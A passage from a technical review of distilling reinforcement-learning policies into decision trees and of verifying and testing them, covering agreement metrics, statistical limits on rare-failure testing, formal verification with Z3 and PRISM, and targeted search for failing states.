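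Even if a surrogate agrees with the network in every state that can occur, its rules may not reflect how the network chooses its actions. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) tested how much the internals of policies can vary when their behavior doesn't. The Rashomon effect occurs when models make the same predictions in different ways.

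One study used a small grid in which a taxi has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The researchers computed an optimal policy and recorded its action in every state. They then trained 100 neural networks on this data set by behavior cloning, changing only the random seed. To compare the networks, they used a program to map every state each network could reach from the starting state, with the probability of each transition, rather than relying on test episodes. Of the 100 networks, 82 had identical maps and always completed all five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine further groups and did not reliably complete the task.

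The paper ranks the ten inputs of each of the 82 networks by saliency, which measures how strongly a small change in an input would change the network's output. One network had fuel second and the taxi's horizontal position third, another had these two the other way round, and a third had the vertical position second. The paper lists 21 networks that share a ranking with at least one other, and these have nine rankings between them. If the list is complete, each of the other 61 has its own ranking, so the 82 networks have 70 different rankings even though they behave identically.

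These differences may be smaller than the count suggests. All 21 listed networks have the same first- and fifth-ranked inputs, and many of the rankings differ only in the order of the less important inputs, whose scores may be close. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure of importance might also group the networks differently. Saliency also measures the effect of changing an input to values that may never occur in play, so networks that behave identically in the states that do occur can still differ in saliency.

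Still, perfect agreement doesn't show that a tree ranks the inputs by importance as the network does. A decision tree that reproduced the shared behavior exactly would have 100% agreement with each of the 82 networks. But the networks rank the inputs differently, so the order implied by the tree's splits could match only some of them. The agreement score would be the same for all 82, so it couldn't identify which ones. In the power grid, the tree could likewise have relied on busbars where the network relies on loadings even with perfect agreement, and raising the 78.3% would not by itself remove that difference.

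Gross and colleagues showed that hidden differences can have consequences once the task changes. They took five of the networks with identical behavior and raised the number of jobs:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

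The figures are exact probabilities of completing all the jobs. With nine or ten jobs, every network fails. A tree that perfectly copied the five-job behavior would copy all five networks equally well, but with seven jobs it could not perfectly copy both network 1, which always fails, and network 2, which always succeeds.

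## Rare and safety-relevant states: what tests and proofs can establish

Agreement and return are averages, so both can be high even when the surrogate fails in the few states where failure is dangerous. If critical states make up 0.1% of all steps, a surrogate that takes the wrong action in every one of them and copies the teacher everywhere else scores 99.9% agreement. Similarly, a cart-pole tree that drops the pole immediately in one episode in 1,000 and lasts 200 steps in the others has an average return of 199.8.

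### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a surrogate fails in one episode in 1,000. The chance that 100 independent test episodes contain no failure is $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$, so about 90% of 100-episode tests would show no failures.

If a test of $n$ episodes has no failures, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the rate $p$ at which such a result would still happen 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives roughly $p = 3/n$.

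| Test episodes, none with a failure | Failure rate still possible | Chance of catching a one-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Kohler and colleagues ran each of their surrogates for 100 episodes, which is a lot for this literature, but a test of that size could still miss a failure that occurs in 3% of episodes.

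Fixed-state tests have the same problem, because only the critical states in the test set show how the surrogate behaves in critical states. If these are 0.1% of steps, a test set of 20,000 states contains about 20 of them. A surrogate that matches the teacher in all 20 could still be wrong in up to 14% of critical states, at 95% confidence, and this bound is higher if several of the 20 come from the same episode.

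*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much random testing it takes to find rare failures. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, a car maker has to drive at least 100 million test miles before it can be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying. In the paper's experiments, a simulated humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester running random episodes would need about 330,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid trained for.

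### One branch in a thousand

Instead of playing episodes, a tester can pick states and look up the policy's action in each one. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* that these lookups hardly help in some problems.

Their example is a game that starts at a root and continues at random into one of $M$ branches, each a long corridor of states. Neither of the two actions affects where the player goes, and every step earns a reward of 1, so all policies earn the same return. The auditor faces one of $M$ policies. Policy $i$ takes the unusual action all the way along branch $i$ and the ordinary action on every other branch. The auditor knows the game and the $M$ possible policies, can ask what the policy does in any state and get an exact answer, and must find out which policy it is.

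With 1,000 branches and 100 questions, the best plan is to ask about 100 different branches. The unusual branch is among them with probability 0.1. Otherwise all the answers are the same, 900 candidates remain, and a guess is right once in 900 times. The chance of success is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{900} = 0.101,$$

or 10.1%. More generally, if an unusual answer in any one state is consistent with at most $b$ of the $M$ policies, an auditor with $n$ questions succeeds with probability at most

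$$\frac{nb + 1}{M}.$$

For a 90% chance of success with 1,000 branches, the auditor needs 899 questions. The word "exponentially" in the title means that the number of questions grows exponentially with the logarithm of the number of policies. Numbering 1,024 policies takes 10 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of questions.

In distillation, suppose the teacher always takes the ordinary action and the surrogate is one of the 1,000 policies. The surrogate's return equals the teacher's, and their agreement is at least 99.9%. A tester has a 9.5% chance of reaching the deviating branch by playing 100 random episodes, and a 10% chance by choosing 100 different branches to test.

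The bound requires all candidates to earn close to the best possible return, so that the reward does not distinguish them. They must also differ measurably in how often they take each action in each state. The number $b$ must be small, which keeps the deviation hidden. The set of candidates must be fixed in advance, for instance as the policies that a certain training process can produce. Shihab and colleagues point out that if any policy is allowed, there may be far more than $M$ near-optimal policies, and the exponential statement no longer follows, although the bound still holds for the $M$ designated policies.

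A large number of equally good policies doesn't by itself make auditing hard. On an 8-by-8 grid with a reward in the far corner, there are 3,432 shortest routes, all optimal. An auditor who asks for the action at the start, follows it to the next state, and asks again identifies the route in 14 questions, because each answer rules out many routes at once. Auditing is also easy if someone supplies a list of representative policies and a small set of states that includes at least one where any two of them differ, because the auditor then needs only one question per state. Shihab and colleagues conclude from this that the difficulty lies in drawing up the list. Their own example doesn't fit this, because the auditor has the full list from the start and still needs about $M$ questions.

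The theorem also assumes that the auditor can only make queries. An auditor who can read the decision tree could go through its leaves and find any branch that it treats differently, because the tree must have a leaf for that branch. The network is harder to search. If the network behaves unusually on one branch and the tree does not reproduce that behavior, reading the tree won't reveal it.

### A perfect score and a counterexample

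A proof covers every state in a region, including those that no test episode reaches. Bastani and colleagues proved a property of a decision tree that plays a toy version of Pong. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom edge. The game ends if the ball gets past the paddle, or after 250 steps. Their neural network averaged the full 250 steps over 50 episodes, and the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it also played perfectly.

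Between bounces the ball moves in a straight line, and each leaf of the tree holds one action, so the state space splits into regions where the next state is a linear function of the current one. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Its vertical speed is at least 1, so 40 steps are enough to cross the screen and return. If this holds, the same argument applies each time the ball returns, and the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. They wrote the 40 steps as linear inequalities and used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of such conditions has a solution, to search for a starting state that violates the property.

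Z3 found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues found a region in which the tree's action was clearly poor, and they added a node at the top of the tree that takes a safer action there. Separately, they tried lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 without changing the tree. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no counterexample remained. The longer paddle changes the game rather than the policy, so it is an option only for someone who can change the equipment.

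The network did not lose from the starting state where the tree lost, so distillation had introduced the flaw. Comparing returns did not reveal it, because the tree and the network had equal returns. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the network also has counterexamples.

A proof also establishes only the property someone specified, and only for the equations used to describe the environment. Their cart-pole proof, that the pole stays up while the cart moves right, covers the first ten steps of an episode under a linear approximation of the physics. They had no equations for the Atari game of Pong, so they could only compute, at five randomly chosen states, how far the state could change before the tree's action changed. A policy can also earn a perfect return without having a desired property. When they tried to prove that a cart-pole tree brings the system back to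 rest, they found that neither the tree nor its network does so, although both earned the full 200, because the reward only requires that the pole not fall. The power-grid tree that overloaded a line also completed its episode with a full score.

### From a proof about a tree to a claim about a network

If the network stays in service, a proof about the tree must be extended to the network. Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal tried this for drones in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, discussed earlier for its unweighted agreement score.

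In their main experiment, five drones on a 20-by-20 grid have to reach three fixed targets together within 200 steps. At each step a drone stays or moves one cell and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight cells. The reward is 10 for each target and 100 for completing the mission, with a penalty of 1 for a collision. The neural teacher completes 73.8% of its missions.

Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 state-action pairs and fitted a tree of depth 15 for each drone. The trees matched the network in 78.2% of held-out states when their inputs were the drone's 14 raw observations. Agreement rose to 97.9%, with a spread of 1.2 points, when the inputs were 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received.

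They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event by working through every state a model can reach. They specified 18 properties, and the trees satisfied 16, including all five that concern safety. The computed probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The trees failed the other two properties because the drones captured all three targets in only 43.8% of missions, where the requirement was 50%, and divided up their roles less often than required.

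The model is not an exact copy of the trees. At each leaf, the drone takes the leaf's action with a probability estimated from held-out data, and a random other action the rest of the time. A joint model of five drones would be too large, so PRISM checks them in pairs and treats the others as random processes, with movements estimated from 1,000 recorded episodes. The collision probability for the team is then at most the sum over all pairs, of which five drones have 10 and seven drones have 21. Farooq and Iqbal state openly that this gives no provably safe upper limit. They do claim that the errors can't matter much. Allowing an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, they get at most 1.68 points for seven drones, and write that the total stays well below the 1% limit. But 1.68 is above the limit by itself, and together with the computed 0.41% it makes about 2.1%. (The 0.08 was how much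 the whole team's collision probability moved when they halved the recorded data, so multiplying it by 21 may be too pessimistic.)

The 0.3% collision probability that PRISM computed also depends on the drones' starting positions. According to the paper, each drone starts in a cell drawn at random from the grid. If the draws were independent, two of the five drones would share a cell at the start in about 2.5% of episodes, eight times the computed probability, so the draw must exclude shared cells. Farooq and Iqbal note that the results don't extend to other starts, such as clustered ones.

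To get from tree to network, they use a bound that follows from the first-disagreement argument. If the trees disagree with the network in a share $\varepsilon$ of states, the probability of a bad event satisfies

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + T\varepsilon.$$

With $T = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.021$, the right-hand side is about 4.2, which tells us nothing about a probability because a probability can't exceed 1, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. If the tree is at 0.3%, the bound can show that the network stays under 1% only if $T\varepsilon$ is at most 0.7%. That allows at most one disagreement in about 29,000 states, or 99.997% agreement. Establishing such a rate would take about 86,000 independent test states with no mismatches, and their test set had 20,000.

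The requirement is stricter for a team, because the team leaves the network's path as soon as any one drone acts differently. The 97.9% is the agreement between a single drone's tree and its network, so with five drones the disagreement per step can be up to five times as high. This raises the bound to 21 and the agreement needed for each drone to 99.9993%.

### What the simulation of the network adds

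Because the bound was useless, Farooq and Iqbal ran the network itself for 10,000 episodes and compared the frequencies with PRISM's results for the trees.

| Property | Requirement | Trees, computed | Network, simulated | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
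| Minimum separation kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

The paper states that the deviations for the safety properties all lie within the 95% intervals. But every deviation in its table is larger than its interval, although the margin for collisions is small enough to be due to rounding. The intervals are the size one would expect from chance in 10,000 episodes, so the computed values do differ from the network's behavior. The differences in the safety properties are small, and the network does better than the trees in all six cases, so the computed values were cautious, but the method doesn't ensure that they always will be. The table leaves out 12 of the 18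 properties, including two of the five safety properties: that the drones don't get stuck, and that they stay within communication range.

The network's simulated collision rate of 0.2%, give or take 0.09 points, is clearly below 1%, and showing this requires neither the trees nor PRISM. If the limit were one in a million, a tester would need about three million episodes without a collision, and 10,000 episodes couldn't show whether the proof's bound holds for the network either. Simulating the network can therefore confirm that the bound carries over only where simulation would have been enough without the proof. The proof is still useful to someone who deploys the trees, provided the model describes them and their surroundings well enough.

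Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing the estimated probabilities in the model with ranges, and expect the collision limit to rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%. That would make the result for the trees more trustworthy, but the 2.1% disagreement between the trees and the network would remain.

### Where the disagreements lie

Farooq and Iqbal looked at where the trees and the network disagree to explain why the safety figures match better than the others. Only 7% of the disagreements occur when another drone is within two cells, and 68% occur when a drone has at least three others in communication range.

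The 7% of disagreements that occur in near-collision states can't be interpreted without knowing the share $q$ of all states that are near-collision states. Since the overall disagreement rate is 2.1%, the rate within near-collision states is $0.07 \times 2.1\% / q$.

| Share of states with another drone within two cells | Disagreement rate in those states |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14.7% |
| 2% | 7.4% |
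| 7% | 2.1% |
| 11% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 0.7% |

If a drone has another within two cells in 7% of states, the trees are exactly as reliable in those states as elsewhere. Five drones placed at random in different cells of the grid would each have a neighbor that close about 11% of the time, and the trees would then do somewhat better there than on average. But the reward penalizes collisions, so the trained drones probably keep further apart. If they come this close in only 1% of states, the trees pick a different action from the network in one near-collision state out of seven. Farooq and Iqbal don't report how often the drones come this close. The 68% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often three others are in range, since drones that gather around the same targets may spend most of their time with that many nearby.

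In a full-length episode, five drones make 1,000 decisions over 200 steps, and 2.1% of these, or 21, differ from the network's. Seven percent of those disagreements, or about 1.5 per episode, occur with another drone within two cells. Collisions are much rarer, so most of these close-range disagreements must be harmless, perhaps because both actions lead away from the other drone. Finding the harmful ones would require checking each disagreement individually.

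### Testing the states that matter most

A tester can look directly for harmful disagreements by choosing states where a mistake would have serious consequences. The simplest way is to reuse VIPER's resampling by worst-action weight, which Bastani and colleagues designed for training. Suppose critical states are 0.1% of the recording and have a weight of 20, while all others have a weight of 0.1. Critical states then make up about 17% of the resampled test set, or about 100 of 600 states. An ordinary sample of 600 would probably include one or none. The surrogate that is wrong in every critical state would score 83% on the resampled test instead of 99.9%.

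This score estimates cost-weighted agreement, so a report shouldn't present it as plain agreement. It also depends on the teacher's value estimates, and if they understate how critical a state is, that state will rarely be sampled. The method can't find states that aren't in the recording.

How often a policy visits a state is a poor guide to the state's importance. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) used a statistical method from software debugging to rank trained policies' decisions by their estimated contribution to success. When they replaced the low-ranked decisions with a simple default action, the simplified policies could perform about as well as the originals. The simplified policies did not perform well when decisions were ranked by how often the policy visited each state.

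With a complete model of the environment, a tester can compute importance without relying on the network's estimates. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, do this for safety. For each state and action, they calculate the highest probability of staying safe that is still achievable after that action. A state is important if this probability differs greatly between its best and worst actions. The procedure then runs as follows:

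1. For every state, compute the probability of staying safe if the policy makes the safest choices wherever the tester hasn't yet looked, and the probability if it makes the most dangerous ones.
2. If even the dangerous choices meet the safety requirement, the state is proven safe. If even the safest choices fail it, the state is proven unsafe.
3. Look up the policy's action in the most important undecided states, and delete the other actions in those states from the model.
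4. Repeat until no state is undecided.

Their small example is a grid of 49 cells in which a robot can face in four directions, giving 196 states. Some cells next to a pool of lava are slippery. The policy network had always started from the same place in training. The procedure classified all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe, after looking up the network's action in 33 of them. Testing states in random order required checking nearly all of them. A second network, trained from random starting states, was safe wherever safety was possible.

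This gives a way to transfer the proof from the network to a tree without the bound with $T\varepsilon$. The classification assumes nothing about the policy in the states the tester never looked up. So if a tree takes the same actions as the network in the 33 states the tester did look up, it has the same verdict in all 196, even if it disagrees with the network in the other 163. Agreement in 17% of the states would then be enough to transfer the proof, provided they are those 33. This applies only to the one safety property and the modelled environment.

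The method has found problems in larger cases, including controllers that fly a drone past buildings in the wind. Pranger and colleagues tested these controllers on 25,517 states at five levels of wind noise. At the two highest levels, the controllers were unsafe in 15 and 775 states from which safe flight was possible, although their designers had built them to be safe. For an Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states, they grouped similar important states and tested a fifth of each group. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the result is no longer a proof, because the controller may behave differently in an untested state than in the rest of its group. For example, such grouping can miss a policy that deviates on one hidden branch.

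### Searching for starts that fail

Many simulators have no usable model but let the tester choose how an episode starts. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the starting conditions, whether an agent will fail. The agent under test fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used episodes from earlier in its training, when it was weaker and failed more often. To find a failure, they sampled many possible starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

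The tests covered five agents on each of two tasks. In a driving simulator, where the starting condition is the shape of the track, the median search took 5 episodes to find a failure, while random testing took about 1,000. In the humanoid task, where the starting condition is a body posture, the median search took 33 episodes and random testing took 110,000.

Such a search finds failures but doesn't show how common they are. To estimate the rate, a tester can draw risky starts more often than they occur and give failures from them less weight. Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the agent fails from 10% of those and never from the others, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who draws hard starts half the time draws them 50 times too often, so each failure from a hard start counts as 1/50. In 1,000 episodes there will be about 500 hard starts and 50 failures, which count as one failure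 and give the correct rate of 0.1%. Ordinary sampling would also average one failure per 1,000 episodes, but the number would often be zero or three. With this kind of correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

The estimate is right on average as long as every start that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. If the predictor assigns a very low risk to a dangerous start, a limited test will probably miss it, and the estimated failure rate will be too low. The approach also relies on the weaker versions of the agent failing in similar ways to the final one.

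For a distilled tree, the surrogates from earlier DAgger rounds could serve as the weaker versions. The search does not distinguish failures that the tree inherited from the teacher network from those that distillation introduced, but running the teacher from each failing start separates the two, as in the toy Pong counterexample. The predictor could also be used to find episodes that contain a disagreement with a large action gap, instead of failures.

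The method would also help in choosing among surrogates when several trees all earn a perfect return and so can't be ranked by it. Uesato and colleagues had the same problem when they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Random testing could not rank the 36 versions that never fell under it. Targeted testing led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen through random testing.

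### Following both policies from the same state

When a search finds a disagreement, comparing what follows under each policy shows whether it matters. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir let both agents continue separately from each disagreement and rank the disagreements by where each agent ends up, because the agents' own estimates of an action can mislead. For example, one driver may overtake on the left and another on the right, each rating the other's choice as poor, and still end up in the same place a few seconds later.

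The output is a set of short videos of the disagreements. In an experiment with 74 participants, Amitai and Amir asked which of two agents was better at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three agents had average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairings, participants who saw the disagreements chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw each agent's most important moments separately. One reason is that two good agents tend to act the same way in the most important moments, so separate videos can look alike even when the agents differ elsewhere. In a second experiment, 45 participants had to identify each agent's driving style in a highway simulator. Participants who saw the disagreement videos did clearly better in one comparison and no better in the other.

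The method has two limitations for finding rare failures. It collected its disagreements from ten episodes, so by the earlier arithmetic it would almost certainly miss a problem that occurs once in 1,000 episodes. Each branch also lasted only five steps in Frogger and ten on the highway, and *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* sets a similar limit. A disagreement that causes harm only after the branch ends will look harmless. For safety, it is better to run both branches to the end of the episode and to start them from states found by a targeted search.
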